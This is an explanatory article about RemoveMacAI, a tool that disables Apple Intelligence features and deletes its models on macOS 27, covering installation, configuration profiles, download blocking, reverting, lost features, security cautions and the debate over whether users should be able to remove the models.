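The owner should copy the complete line from the project's GitHub page, because a script from a lookalike address could do anything. `curl` downloads the script, and `| bash` runs it before the owner has seen it. Without `| bash`, Terminal prints the script instead of running it, so the owner can read it first.

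Accounts differ on what happens next. SoftAntenna describes installation as a separate step, after which the owner runs `removemacai`. Zorz describes a single command that leads straight to the list of active features and a request for confirmation. Someone who wants to explore the tool before deleting anything should therefore be ready to decline that request if it appears. Declining should leave the Mac unchanged, apart from the newly installed command.

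Zorz reported that Lahore says the tool makes no network requests and collects no data. Installing it does, however, require downloading the script from GitHub.

### Reading the current state and previewing the changes

The first step is to run `removemacai status`, which shows which features are on or off and how much disk space the models take up. The owner should write down that size and the available disk space. The size may well differ from the Apple Intelligence figure on the Storage page, which tends to be too high.

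`removemacai features` then prints the names that the owner can use with `--keep`. The option requires an exact match, and the listed names may differ from those in Apple's menus.

The `--keep` option leaves a feature as it is. According to SoftAntenna, a feature that is already off stays off until the owner enables it. For example, if the owner had switched off notification summaries, naming them after `--keep` won't turn them back on.

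The dry run shows what the tool would change on this Mac. It's worth reading even for someone who wants everything gone, because the list may include features they use but don't think of as AI, such as the grey text predictions that appear while typing. The tool also shows its changes before a real run and waits for the owner to confirm them.

### Approving the configuration profile

Once the owner confirms, RemoveMacAI opens System Settings and shows its configuration profile. The owner has to review and install the profile there, usually with an administrator's password. In recent versions of macOS, installed profiles are under General > Device Management.

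The profile turns features off by setting Apple's restriction keys to "false". The main ones for Apple Intelligence are:

| Restriction key | What it controls |
|---|---|
| `allowAssistant` | Siri |
| `allowWritingTools` | Writing Tools |
| `allowGenmoji` | Genmoji |
| `allowImagePlayground` | Image Playground |
| `allowExternalIntelligenceIntegrations` | ChatGPT and other outside services |
| `allowMailSummary` | Summaries in Mail |
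| `allowMailSmartReplies` | Smart replies in Mail |
| `allowSafariSummary` | Summaries in Safari |

Lahore's profile may not use exactly this set. The owner can open it in System Settings to see what it restricts.

A restriction is stronger than an ordinary setting. If someone turns off a feature in System Settings, they or a macOS update can turn it back on. While a profile blocks the feature, macOS keeps it off and usually hides or dims the control. This should stop updates from turning Apple Intelligence back on, as they did in macOS 15, to users' annoyance.

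The keys don't cover everything, though. Apple has described `allowMailSummary`, for example, as blocking summaries a user requests by hand but not automatic ones. Some features on RemoveMacAI's list, such as Clean Up in Photos, have no obvious key. Deleting the models they run on would stop these features anyway.

macOS requires the owner's approval even though the owner has just confirmed the same thing in Terminal. It can't distinguish an installation started by a person from one started by a malicious program. Before macOS 11, released in 2020, a program with administrator rights could install a profile from the command line without showing it to anyone. Adware makers used this to force a browser to open their own search page, and if victims changed the setting, the change didn't last. That is probably why Apple now requires a click in System Settings. Organisations can still install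 profiles without asking each user, but only on Macs enrolled in their management system.

The approval window is also a chance to check the tool's profile. RemoveMacAI doesn't need a certificate, a VPN or an email account, so a profile that contains any of these is a reason to cancel.

If the owner closes System Settings without installing the profile, the restrictions and the download block don't take effect. Running `removemacai status` afterwards shows whether anything else has changed.

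### Removing the models through the asset service

RemoveMacAI can delete the models while SIP stays on, even though SIP protects their folder. This is possible because SIP lets certain Apple programs change the folder, since macOS has to install and update the models there. SIP recognises these programs by Apple's digital signature and blocks all others, even those with an administrator's password.

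The asset service is one of the programs that SIP exempts from its restrictions. RemoveMacAI gets the service to remove the models, so the owner doesn't have to use Recovery.

Removing the models through the service probably has another advantage over deleting the folders by hand. The service keeps a record of the files it has installed. When someone deletes a folder from Recovery, that record no longer matches the disk, and the service may replace the missing files. Having the service remove them should keep the record correct.

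### Sending new downloads to a closed port

The profile also changes where macOS looks for the removed models, because an accurate record alone wouldn't stop macOS from downloading a model again the next time it needed one.

The profile replaces the download address for a removed model with one that points to the Mac itself, at a port (a numbered endpoint for network connections) where no program is listening. When macOS tries to download the model, the connection is refused immediately and macOS gives up. It may try again later, but the result will be the same, and the request never reaches Apple.

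Zorz wrote that the profile redirects "each removed model's download", which suggests a separate redirection for every model. Fonts, dictionaries and macOS updates should therefore download normally. Unlike Low Data Mode, the redirection applies on every network the Mac joins.

### An example: keeping Writing Tools and Clean Up

Suppose someone uses Writing Tools to proofread emails and Clean Up to erase strangers from holiday photos, but wants nothing else from Apple Intelligence. In Terminal, the run would go as follows:

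1. Enter `removemacai status` and note the size of the models.
2. Enter `removemacai features` and find the names for Writing Tools and Clean Up.
3. Enter `removemacai off --keep <features> --dry-run`, with the two names in place of `<features>`.
4. Check that neither feature appears among the planned changes.
5. Enter the same command without `--dry-run`, and confirm.
6. Install the profile in System Settings.
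7. Enter `removemacai status` again.

Step 4 matters most because a misspelt name or the wrong separator between the two names could remove a feature the owner meant to keep. The two options should work together in one command. If the tool rejects the combination, the owner can leave out `--dry-run` and check the list shown before the confirmation prompt.

Keeping a feature with `--keep` almost certainly keeps its model too. Papp wrote that the tool turns off individual features and deletes "the models behind them", and the redirection applies only to removed models. It would also make little sense to keep the Writing Tools menu but delete the model that does the rewriting.

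Keeping Writing Tools therefore takes a lot of disk space, because it needs the language model, which is probably the largest of the files. Other text features share that model. In 2024, Apple said it adapts one on-device language model to different tasks with small add-on files, each typically tens of megabytes. If macOS 27 still works this way, turning off summaries and smart replies frees almost no space as long as Writing Tools stays.

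The owner in the example would still recover the space taken by the image generator, roughly 3 GB if it hasn't grown since macOS 26. With the smaller models included, such as the one for Xcode, a total saving of 3 to 5 GB seems plausible, compared with about 12 GB for a full removal. This is an estimate because no measurement of a partial run has been published. The difference between the two status readings will show the actual saving on a particular Mac.

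Someone who keeps only Clean Up should free much more space, possibly close to the full 12 GB. Clean Up edits pictures with its own model, so they can delete the language model.

Keeping Writing Tools also keeps Apple's language model, so other developers' apps that rely on it may continue to work. But the owner loses Compose, the part of Writing Tools that uses ChatGPT to write new text, unless they also keep the ChatGPT extension.

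The owner also cannot limit Writing Tools to on-device processing. The *Apple Intelligence Management* thread confirmed that Apple offers no way to allow only the on-device features, so Writing Tools may still send some requests to Apple's servers.

### Checking the result

The second `removemacai status` should show the chosen features as off and a smaller total for the models. After a full removal, the user can also check that the Siri icon is gone from the menu bar and that Writing Tools no longer appears when they right-click selected text. An app that was open during the run may need a restart before its menus change.

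The available disk space may take a day to increase if Time Machine has a snapshot that includes the models. If it hasn't increased by then, the model total in the status reading can help find the reason. A low total suggests that the deletion worked and something else is taking up the space. A high total means the models are still there or have returned.

The owner can check whether the download block is working by running the command again after the next restart, which is when some people who deleted the folders by hand found that the models had returned. If the models return after a RemoveMacAI run, the most likely cause is that the owner never finished installing the profile. The profile should appear in the list under Device Management.

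TechRadar's hands-on test doesn't clearly show how much space the app freed. One of the article's two headlines presents 12 GB as a result, the other presents it as only the app's claim, and the summary gives "up to 12GB". The press had been reporting the same round number since 5 October, eight days before Blake's article, so it is safer to treat it as the advertised figure than as a measurement from Blake's Mac.

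Blake's trial is better evidence of what the app is like to use. Blake reported that it comes with "some scary warnings that shouldn't be ignored". The warnings are worth reading even for people who choose the app because it looks friendlier, since its buttons make the same changes as the commands.

### Undoing the changes

To undo a run, the owner enters `removemacai revert`. The app also has an Undo Everything button that reverses all the changes in one click, according to Pseric (2026) in *RemoveMacAI：關閉 Apple Intelligence 並刪除模型佔用空間* ("RemoveMacAI: turn off Apple Intelligence and delete the models taking up space"), on the Taiwanese software site free.com.tw.

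Reverting restores the settings that were in place before the run, so a feature that the owner had already switched off should stay off. It also removes the restrictions and the redirected download addresses, so macOS can reach Apple's servers for the models again.

After a revert, the Mac doesn't download the models again until a feature needs them, so the first attempt to use Writing Tools or Image Playground may fail or involve a wait. Downloading 12 GB takes at least 16 minutes on a 100-megabit connection and at least 80 minutes on a 20-megabit one. The Mac also needs enough free space for the models, so an owner who has filled the recovered 12 GB will have to clear some of it first.

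`revert` undoes everything at once, so restoring a single feature takes two steps. If the owner in the example wanted Image Playground back, they would have to run `revert` and then `off --keep` with all three names. Running only the second command wouldn't restore Image Playground, which is already off. The language model stays on the disk, so macOS would only need to download the image generator. The app may make this simpler because it lets people choose individual features.

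Anyone removing RemoveMacAI itself should run `revert` before deleting it. Deleting the tool leaves its installed profile in macOS, where it continues to block features and downloads. An owner who has already deleted the tool can reinstall it and run `revert`, or remove the profile by hand under Device Management. Removing the profile by hand lifts its restrictions and lets the models download again, but it may not restore other settings that the tool changed.

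A revert also can't lift restrictions set by someone else, such as an employer or school that has installed its own profile on the Mac. When two profiles conflict, macOS applies the stricter rule. A feature that is still blocked after a revert may therefore have been unavailable from the start, which the first status reading would have shown.

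## What stops working and what can go wrong

A full removal with RemoveMacAI disables more than Apple's old master switch did. It also turns off Siri, which has been on the Mac since 2016, and the grey inline text predictions, which arrived a year before Apple Intelligence. Some functions in other developers' apps stop working too. The main risks arise when Apple updates macOS or Lahore changes the tool.

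### Features that stop working

Zorz gave the fullest list of losses, which this table groups by use:

| Use | What stops working |
|---|---|
| Siri | The assistant itself, "Hey Siri" and the menu bar icon |
| Writing | Writing Tools, smart replies in Mail, inline text predictions |
| Summaries | Summaries in Mail, Messages, Safari, Notes and notifications |
| Pictures | Genmoji, Image Playground, Spatial Photos, Clean Up in Photos |
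| Visual search | Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what is in a picture or on the screen |
| Calendar | Editing events in ordinary language |
| Automation | The Use Model action in Shortcuts |
| Programming | Predictive code completion in Xcode |
| Outside services | The ChatGPT extension |

The restriction applies to all of Siri, so Siri Classic will probably stop working too, along with simple spoken requests such as setting a timer. This may annoy people who have no interest in Apple's newer AI. Keeping the older assistant requires exempting Siri from the removal. Siri should keep working on the owner's iPhone, because the profile applies only to the Mac.

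Siri AI is a bigger loss for people who like it. Apple's guide *Get started with Apple Intelligence on your Mac* describes an assistant that understands personal context and what is on the screen, with an app that keeps all its conversations. Apple also wants Siri AI to operate other developers' apps, but this still needs work. A developer testing the macOS 27.3 beta wrote on Apple's developer forum that Siri never used the actions their app offered. Giving up Siri AI may therefore be a bigger loss in a year than it is now.

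The Photos list may be incomplete. Zorz named only Clean Up, but the Swedish version of Apple's guide also describes an edit that extends a picture beyond its original frame and one that changes its perspective. People who use either edit should look for it in the dry run. Pictures already edited or generated should be safe, since Photos doesn't need the model to display them.

A broken shortcut is easier to miss. The Use Model action sends material to an AI model and passes the answer to the next step. Someone who uses it in a shortcut that sorts receipts once a month may not notice for weeks that the shortcut has stopped working. It's worth checking the Shortcuts app for this action before deleting anything.

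Programmers may lose other companies' assistants in Xcode as well as code completion. In the forum thread *No AI model available in Xcode Settings → Intelligence*, a developer on macOS 26.6.2 found only chatbots in Xcode's settings, and no built-in model. A member called GayleDDS replied that Apple Intelligence had to be on, and quoted Apple's release notes for Xcode 26, which require this for "coding intelligence features". Those features include assistants from other companies. The requirement may be less strict than it sounds, because the developer could still see the chatbots in the list. Even so, anyone who depends on an assistant in Xcode should test it right after a removal.

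macOS keeps one set of models for all user accounts, so deleting them on a shared Mac affects everyone who uses it. The 12 GB that one person deletes may include the proofreader that someone else uses every day.

### Apps that use Apple's language model

Apps that use the Foundation Models framework rely on Apple's language model instead of including their own, and they can't restore it after RemoveMacAI deletes it. The framework lets an app check whether the model is available and, if it isn't, gives a reason, such as Apple Intelligence being off or the model not being ready. A careful developer uses that information to hide the feature or explain the problem. After a removal, though, an app might treat the model as still downloading and ask the user to wait, even though the profile will block that download indefinitely.

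MarkChat, a chat app for developers who want to experiment with a local model, would be useless without the models. Watson's *MarkChat* page lists both Apple Intelligence and the system language model as requirements. An app that uses the model only for a small feature, such as adding automatic titles to notes, would lose little.

Apple's `fm` command, which gives access to the on-device model from Terminal, would also stop working. On 10 October eclecticlight.co recommended trying it, calling it free and completely private. Four days later the site tested the Tips app, `fm`, Ask Siri and Google's AI Overview with three challenging questions about using a Mac, and found that some did surprisingly well. A full removal would take away `fm` and Ask Siri.

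Many people won't know whether they use any of these features. They can check the Apple Intelligence Report, a record that macOS keeps of AI requests. The raw report is hard to read, so eclecticlight.co released AIRer, an app that lays out the contents. The site has used such reports to examine proofreading, image generation and a Siri request about a picture. An empty report suggests that the owner would lose little by deleting the models, but it may cover only recent days and may omit some requests from other apps.

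### What keeps working

Dictation still works because it has its own setting and speech models. In *This Tool Will Rid Apple Intelligence AI Integration From macOS 27*, Velasco (2026) was surprised that it did. It is probably the most important feature that still works, since some people dictate because typing is difficult or painful for them.

Live Text, which copies words out of pictures, and Visual Look Up, which identifies plants and landmarks, have been on the Mac since 2021. Neither is on the published lists of lost features, so both should keep working. AI apps from other companies should also work if they include their own model or use a server. For instance, the ChatGPT app doesn't need the ChatGPT extension, which only connects ChatGPT to Siri and Writing Tools.

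Activity Monitor, the Mac's list of running programs, will still show the Siri process that runs the Spotlight window. TechSpot's *This script removes Apple Intelligence from macOS 27* suggested this process may also handle other protected tasks, so there is no reason to force it to quit.

### 9to5Mac's warning

The most prominent warning about RemoveMacAI came from 9to5Mac on 5 October, when Mendes presented it as a way to free storage but told readers in the headline to "think twice before using it". SoftAntenna, which credited that article as its source the next day, gave three reasons for caution:

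- Apple may change the inner workings of macOS, so that the tool can no longer delete the models or does something unexpected.
- Apps that use Apple's on-device models may lose functions or stop working.
- Apple may tighten macOS against the tool, or the project may disappear from GitHub.

SoftAntenna didn't say whether these reasons came from Mendes or were its own. The second is a known effect of the removal, while the other two are predictions. None of them involves malware or lost documents.

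The least worrying risk seems to be that the project disappears. RemoveMacAI relies on restrictions that Apple provides, so Apple would have a weak case for having it taken down. An installed profile would keep working without the GitHub page, and the Mac's owner could still remove the profile in System Settings. Forks on GitHub also preserve the code, but they would be a last resort because whoever owns a fork can change it.

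### Failures so far and the effect of updates

Zorz, Nicolas, Velasco and TechSpot did not mention RemoveMacAI failing on any Mac. But they all wrote on 5 or 6 October, too early to know how well the tool would work on macOS 27.2 and later updates. It's sensible to search the project's GitHub issues for the Mac's macOS version before running the tool, including closed issues, because these may describe problems that Lahore has fixed only in a newer release of the tool.

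macOS restores deleted models unless something stops it. TechSpot reported that macOS 27 downloads them again during updates, even if the owner has turned the features off. The problem appeared soon after Apple Intelligence came to the Mac. In December 2024, a user complained in the Apple forum thread *How can I remove Apple Intelligence from my Mac* that macOS downloaded the model folder again every time they deleted it, although Apple Intelligence was off. Another member pointed out that the Mac had 202 GB free and called the 5 GB in question "a drop in the bucket".

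Lahore's answer to this is the download block. Nicolas reported that, according to the project description, the block stays in place after system updates. TechSpot repeated this as a fact, while Velasco wrote more cautiously that the block "should remain" because it is part of a profile. That reasoning is sound, since companies couldn't manage their Macs if every update deleted their profiles. But a profile can stay installed after an update and no longer block the download.

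The redirected downloads are probably the weakest part. If Apple changes how macOS finds a model's address, macOS may ignore the redirection. An update could also introduce a model with a new name, which the profile wouldn't cover if it redirects only the models the tool removed. The restrictions on features seem more likely to keep working, because companies and schools depend on them too.

The most likely failure is therefore that Apple Intelligence stays off but some of the models return. After an update, the owner would have several gigabytes less free space, and the tool's status reading would show a larger total for the models. This wouldn't damage the Mac, but someone who had already filled the recovered space might run short of room. A new version of RemoveMacAI might fix the problem, or the owner could run the existing version again.

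Apple appears to have already blocked one unofficial workaround in macOS 27. During the summer's beta tests, a Terminal command let people skip the waiting list for Siri AI. On 24 June, MacRumors (2026) reported that the command no longer worked for some people in the second beta, and that testers who had used it in the first were back on the list after updating. This may be because Apple moved the check from the Mac to its own servers.

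This is only a partial precedent. The command gave people early access to a service that Apple was still rationing, perhaps for lack of server capacity, so Apple had a good reason to block it. RemoveMacAI instead removes models, and each Mac without them means one fewer download for Apple to serve. But the episode shows that an update can undo a popular workaround without announcement.

Testers could stay on the first beta to keep their early access. On a Mac that someone relies on, though, it's better to install updates and check the models afterwards than to delay updates to protect RemoveMacAI's block, because updates also fix security flaws.

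### Problems after a removal or a revert

A forgotten profile is likely to cause confusion rather than harm. Months after deleting the tool, the owner may find a dimmed switch in System Settings, or a message that an organisation manages the setting. That can be alarming on a private Mac, because malicious profiles produce similar messages. Device Management should show which profile is responsible. If Apple ever brings back a switch for Apple Intelligence, an old profile might also block it.

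Anyone selling or giving away the Mac should first run the revert command or erase the machine completely, which also removes the profile. Employees should ask before installing a profile on a work Mac, because management software can usually list the profiles on it.

Reverting can also go wrong, because the Mac has to download the models from Apple again. In *Mac stuck downloading Apple Intelligence models at 100% for too long* (2025), the owner of a MacBook Air with macOS 26.0 reported that the features had worked until the Mac indicated that the models needed downloading. Progress reached 100%, but the download still hadn't finished after a night. RemoveMacAI wasn't involved, and one case doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, someone who needs Writing Tools for work shouldn't wait until the night before to restore it.

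Accounts also differ on which settings a revert restores. TechSpot wrote that it returns the AI features to their default settings, whereas Zorz and Nicolas wrote that it restores the previous ones. If the defaults return, notification summaries that someone had turned off before using the tool might come back on. Zorz and Nicolas's account fits better with SoftAntenna's description of a command that undoes only what RemoveMacAI has changed. Checking the settings after a revert will show which account is right.

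### Running code from a small project

RemoveMacAI comes from one developer, and its many GitHub stars don't mean that many people have read the code. The code is public, so a programmer can check Lahore's assurance that the tool collects no data. Zorz advised reading the code before running a script straight from the internet, but most Mac owners don't understand code well enough to check it, so they have to trust either Lahore or the people who do.

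The install script needs the most caution. macOS normally checks a new app from the web before opening it for the first time, but a script piped from `curl` to `bash` avoids this check. It can then do almost anything the user can do, including reading or deleting documents. If the user has given Terminal Full Disk Access, the script has that too. An eclecticlight.co article about AI agents warned on 6 October that this permission gives access to a Mac's most sensitive data. Turning it off for Terminal before running unfamiliar code is a simple precaution.

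The install command that SoftAntenna printed downloads the script from the project's main branch, which holds the current version of the code. The same command may therefore download a different script in December from the one an expert approved in October. Anyone who took over Lahore's GitHub account could replace the script, and new users would have no obvious sign of it.

A fake page is the more common danger. In January 2025, criminals used a Google advert to send people to a copy of Homebrew's website, where the install command put password-stealing malware on their Macs. RemoveMacAI is an attractive target for imitation because it became famous in a week and many people install it by pasting a command into Terminal. Following a link from a reputable article is safer than clicking on an advert or copying a command from a forum post.

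Using the app avoids running the command in Terminal, and macOS can check the app before it opens. Users still have to trust Lahore, because the app makes the same changes as the command. If macOS warns that it can't verify the app, the download may still be genuine, since some small developers don't submit their software to Apple for checking. But the warning is a good reason to stop and compare the download's source with the project's own page.

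Installing through Homebrew doesn't guarantee that anyone has reviewed the code. Homebrew's maintainers look over the packages in its main collection, but anyone can publish a separate collection, called a tap. If the install command contains Lahore's username, the package comes from a tap.

These are the usual risks of running a stranger's software, and none of this is evidence against Lahore. They matter more on a Mac that holds client records than on one used mainly for films.

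### A tool that does more than before

The newer functions for analytics, ads and pop-ups could surprise an early user who updates RemoveMacAI through Homebrew and runs it again after a macOS update.

Most owners would probably welcome some of the additions. They lose very little by turning off analytics, which send Apple information about crashes and use. Turning off pop-ups is less clearly helpful, because some carry useful reminders. The problem would be a missing message or a dimmed setting that the owner doesn't connect with a tool for removing AI.

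Every extra function is also one more thing the next macOS update can break, and makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem. The simplest protection is to do a dry run before every real run, including repeat runs, and to decline anything unrelated to Apple Intelligence. An older release would avoid the additions but lack any later fixes.

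## Whether users should be able to remove the models

RemoveMacAI unofficially restores a choice that Apple offered until macOS 26. Most of the good arguments for putting AI models on every Mac justify installing the models by default, but not preventing owners who never use them from deleting them.

### What Apple has said

Apple doesn't appear to have given a public reason for dropping the master switch. It has made only a general case for building AI into everything. When Apple (2026) announced its new AI features in June, its software chief, Craig Federighi, said that helpful AI had to be "deeply integrated into the products" people "rely on every day" and respect their privacy. Apple's Mac guide now describes Apple Intelligence as built into all apps and experiences in macOS 27. Federighi and his colleague Greg Joswiak said much the same in a 2025 interview, according to 9to5Mac's *Craig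 Federighi explains why Apple made a Siri chatbot app after all*.

None of this rules out an off switch, since macOS still had one when Apple was already talking about integration. In a June list of new features, Apple (2026) promised them to "users who enable Apple Intelligence", although the first beta had no switch for enabling it. The phrase may have been left over from earlier announcements.

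A reader of Michael Tsai's blog suspected that Apple's motive was to tell shareholders that all its devices run Apple Intelligence. It's also possible that a single switch became awkward to maintain once Siri AI took over part of Spotlight. There is no good evidence for either explanation.

### The case for treating the models as part of macOS

John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, made the best-known argument in one sentence on Mastodon in June. *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* quotes him as thinking that asking for a systemwide switch "is like asking for a switch to turn off Spotlight."

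The comparison with Spotlight is reasonable because Apple's language model is becoming a similar shared service. Spotlight includes a search box and an index that Mail, the Finder and other apps also use to find things. Someone who turns off the index will break searches they didn't know relied on Spotlight. Several macOS features and other developers' apps likewise use the same copy of the language model.

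Developers benefit most if they can count on the model being installed, since few people would download several gigabytes for one small app feature. In *apfel*, Arthur-Ficial introduces a tool that gives developers and users access to Apple's model without a cloud service, starting from the premise that every Apple silicon Mac has included a language model since macOS 26. That premise is much closer to true in macOS 27 than in macOS 26, where owners could still switch the model off.

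But developers already can't rely on the model completely, because Apple Intelligence isn't available in every language or region. Apple also withdraws features that developers use. *Apple Intelligence in appleOS 27* (2026), another of Tsai's posts, quotes Apple's notice that ImageCreator, which let apps generate pictures, no longer works in macOS 27. This affected every app that used it on every updated Mac, a far greater disruption than a few owners deleting a model would cause.

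The privacy argument for installing the models by default is stronger. Without a model on the Mac, a request to proofread a letter would have to go to a server. Many people would never install an optional 12 GB download, so including it by default keeps more requests on the machine. This is a good reason to install the models, but only for people who use the features, because everyone else has no requests to send to a server.

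*Apple Intelligence Management* confirmed that even people who want local processing can't require it. This choice by Apple weakens the privacy argument a little further.

A member of Apple's support forum put the case more bluntly in February 2025, in *How to completely remove Apple Intelligence (from a MacBook Pro)*. The member argued that users don't own macOS and can't choose only the parts they want, and wrote, "But remove it, you cannot." That was wrong at the time, at least according to Apple, whose switch was supposed to delete the models. It became a fair description of Apple's settings 19 months later.

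### The case for a switch and a way to delete

Tsai replied to Gruber that people can turn off Spotlight, both the index and the search window, and that this is a good thing. The only exception Tsai gave was the index on certain Time Machine backup disks. This is a good answer because it accepts Gruber's comparison. Apple lets owners turn off one shared service, even though some searches then stop working, so it could let them turn off another.

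Many of the objections are about control as much as disk space. Rodrigo Ghedin, who writes Manual do Usuário, called the old optional arrangement a "show of respect for its customers". In *macOS Golden Gate 27*, a June thread on the Mac Power Users forum, one member complained of losing disk space and "more importantly control", and also worried about heat and battery wear. Another member had gone back to macOS 15, partly because the AI was getting harder to disable. Some of the early anger was based on overestimates of the models' size. This second member had heard that they would take 70 GB, twice the highest figure later reported in the press.

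People who like AI can want a switch too. In "Is AI worth 30 GB?" (The Eclectic Light Company, 20 September 2026), Howard Oakley raised the idea of a single switch, while granting that the new features go far beyond older ones such as Visual Look Up. Oakley later released AIRer and recommended the `fm` command, which suggests that he does not reject AI.

Apple's earlier approach had also won it some goodwill. Neowin's *This app promises to remove all the AI bloat from Windows 11* described a script much like RemoveMacAI and contrasted Windows with Apple's single toggle, which the writer liked despite finding Apple Intelligence underwhelming. As late as April 2026, AppleInsider's *iOS 27 will offer a range of AI features* (2026) said that anyone who didn't want AI could "just ignore it or turn it off." Two months later, users could still ignore it but could no longer turn it off.

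By 7 October Gruber had become more sympathetic to letting users remove the models. In a passage Tsai added to the June post, Gruber wrote that a dozen gigabytes is meaningful on a Mac with 256 or even 512 GB of storage. Gruber also wrote that some institutions with rules against AI won't allow macOS 27 until they can remove Apple Intelligence, and so won't buy new Macs that can't run anything older.

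The passage doesn't name any of these institutions, though the problem is plausible. Blocking the features with management software should satisfy a rule against using AI, but not a rule against having AI software on the machine.

### Whether the models can be separated from macOS

The models can be separated from the rest of the system. A Mac running macOS 26 worked without them, and both RemoveMacAI and AppleInsider's manual deletion suggest the same is true of macOS 27.

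The features are harder to separate because Siri AI is now integrated with both the older Siri and Spotlight. If Apple brought back a single switch, it would have to decide whether the switch covered features such as inline text predictions and dictation, and some users would dislike whatever it decided.

Gruber's comparison therefore works better for the features than for the files. Apple could put a delete button next to Apple Intelligence on the Storage page without deciding what counts as AI. The button would need to list the features that would stop working and offer to download the models again later. Apple would probably get some support calls from people who had forgotten they deleted the models, but that seems a minor drawback.

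### Who pays for the storage

Heer doesn't object to local models, but argues that if Apple now considers them a core part of the system, it should give its cheapest Macs more than 256 GB of storage to make room for them. Heer suspects that Apple hasn't done so because of the industry's memory shortage and to protect its profit margins. MacTechNews wrote in October that running AI locally is a good reason to have the models, but that people who don't use them still lose the space, and that Apple charges a lot for larger drives.

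At Apple's prices, the space itself isn't worth much. Upgrading from 1 TB to 2 TB on the MacBook Pros announced in October costs $500 (Gruber, 2026), which is about 50 cents per gigabyte, or $7 for 14 GB.

But nobody can buy just 14 GB more. Most Macs can't take a larger internal drive after purchase, so an owner who runs out of space has to use an external drive, pay for iCloud or replace the computer. One such owner posted in the MacRumors forum thread *Not enough space on 256GB Mac mini*. macOS required 24.7 GB of free space to install version 26, and the owner had already moved everything possible off the drive. Apple Intelligence was taking up 10 GB despite being switched off. Another member replied that the disk was too full in any case, which was probably right, but those 10 GB were the easiest part to give up.

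Heer's remedy of putting a bigger drive in every entry-level Mac would help future buyers, but not people who already own a 256 GB Mac or people who object to having the models at all. A delete button would help both of these groups and would cost Apple much less.

### Consent and the comparison with Chrome

MacRumors reported that macOS 27 downloads its model the next time the Mac is online after installation, and that the owner can't prevent it. Someone who agreed to install the system may therefore not have realised that several more gigabytes would follow. There were similar complaints about macOS 15. A MacBook Pro owner wrote in *How to completely remove Apple Intelligence (from a MacBook Pro)* that the first sign was a sudden loss of 9 GB of free space, with no warning and no option to refuse.

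Requiring consent for every system download would be unreasonable, because macOS fetches security data and other small files all the time and people would soon approve the requests without reading them. Security data also protects everyone who uses the Mac. An image generator is optional, and a 12 GB download can use up a month's mobile data allowance. Showing the download's size beforehand, with a button to decline, would resolve most of this complaint.

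Google faced a similar complaint about its Chrome browser a few months earlier. Tsai's June post links to one from 14 May titled "Chrome's Huge weights.bin File". That file holds Gemini Nano, Google's small language model, and takes up about 4 GB. Chrome downloads it in the background for features such as scam detection, and some users found it only when they looked for missing disk space.

Google had less excuse than Apple, because people expect a browser to be fairly small and may not know that it contains a language model, whereas Apple had advertised its AI features heavily. But Chrome's users could avoid the model more easily. They could switch to another browser in a few minutes, and Google had begun adding a setting that turns off and deletes the model. Chrome also deletes the model automatically when disk space runs low, according to Google's developer documentation. Apple could adopt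 either feature.

### How many people removed the models

Nobody knows how many people have removed the models, and none of the articles below gives a count. The headlines suggest a mass movement, with Landymore describing Mac users "nuking every trace" of Apple's AI and Slashdot describing them reclaiming 12 GB or more. Ubergizmo's *Apple Intelligence Storage Issues Spark User Backlash On Mac And iPhone* (2026) reported "widespread user criticism" two weeks before the tool became famous, but its main evidence was a few storage readings, one of them from Reddit.

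Landymore concluded from the project's GitHub stars and forks and its Reddit upvotes that there was clearly a demand. There was certainly some, but stars and upvotes don't show how much. Starring a project takes one click and doesn't require a Mac, and many people who run a tool never star it. Some people may have upvoted the project only because they enjoyed seeing Apple embarrassed.

There is no published download count for RemoveMacAI, and one wouldn't show how many people have used it. GitHub counts downloads of a packaged app, but not of a script fetched straight from the project's code, which is how RemoveMacAI's install command works. It also counts the same person again after every update. If the tool makes no network requests, as Lahore says, he can't know how many people have used it either.

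RemoveMacAI has probably been run on only a small share of Macs. If 100 people had run it for each of the nearly 2,000 stars it had by 10 October, that would be about 200,000 people, or 0.2% of the 100 million Macs that Apple said in 2018 were in active use. The ratio of 100 users per star is invented, but it is fairly generous.

That would fit the view in *Apple may have to officially support Apple Intelligence removal on Macs* (Lovejoy, 2026) that people who reject all AI tools are a "vocal minority". But Lovejoy based this on readers' comments, which are no better than stars for measuring a minority's size.

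The tool's users are also only some of the people who object, since those who object most strongly may never have installed macOS 27. Several commenters on Tsai's post said they would stay on an older version or move to Linux, including one who had used Apple products for over 40 years. Developers are less able to put off upgrading because they need recent versions of Xcode to publish apps. One commenter estimated that they could leave a Mac out of date for only about 18 months.

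Lovejoy also reported a suggestion that Apple might have to support removal officially to protect Mac sales. Apple's results of 2 November are only weak evidence on this. Mac revenue rose 23.7% on a year earlier, which doesn't suggest a boycott, but the results covered July to September, and macOS 27 was out for only about the last two weeks. Apple had also raised the prices of most of its products just before July, so revenue may have grown faster than the number of Macs sold. The October to December results will be a better test, though it would still be hard to spot a few institutions delaying their orders.

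Apple may have better evidence than anyone else, because its analytics could show how many of the users who agreed to share data turned off the master switch in macOS 15 and 26. It doesn't appear to have published that number.
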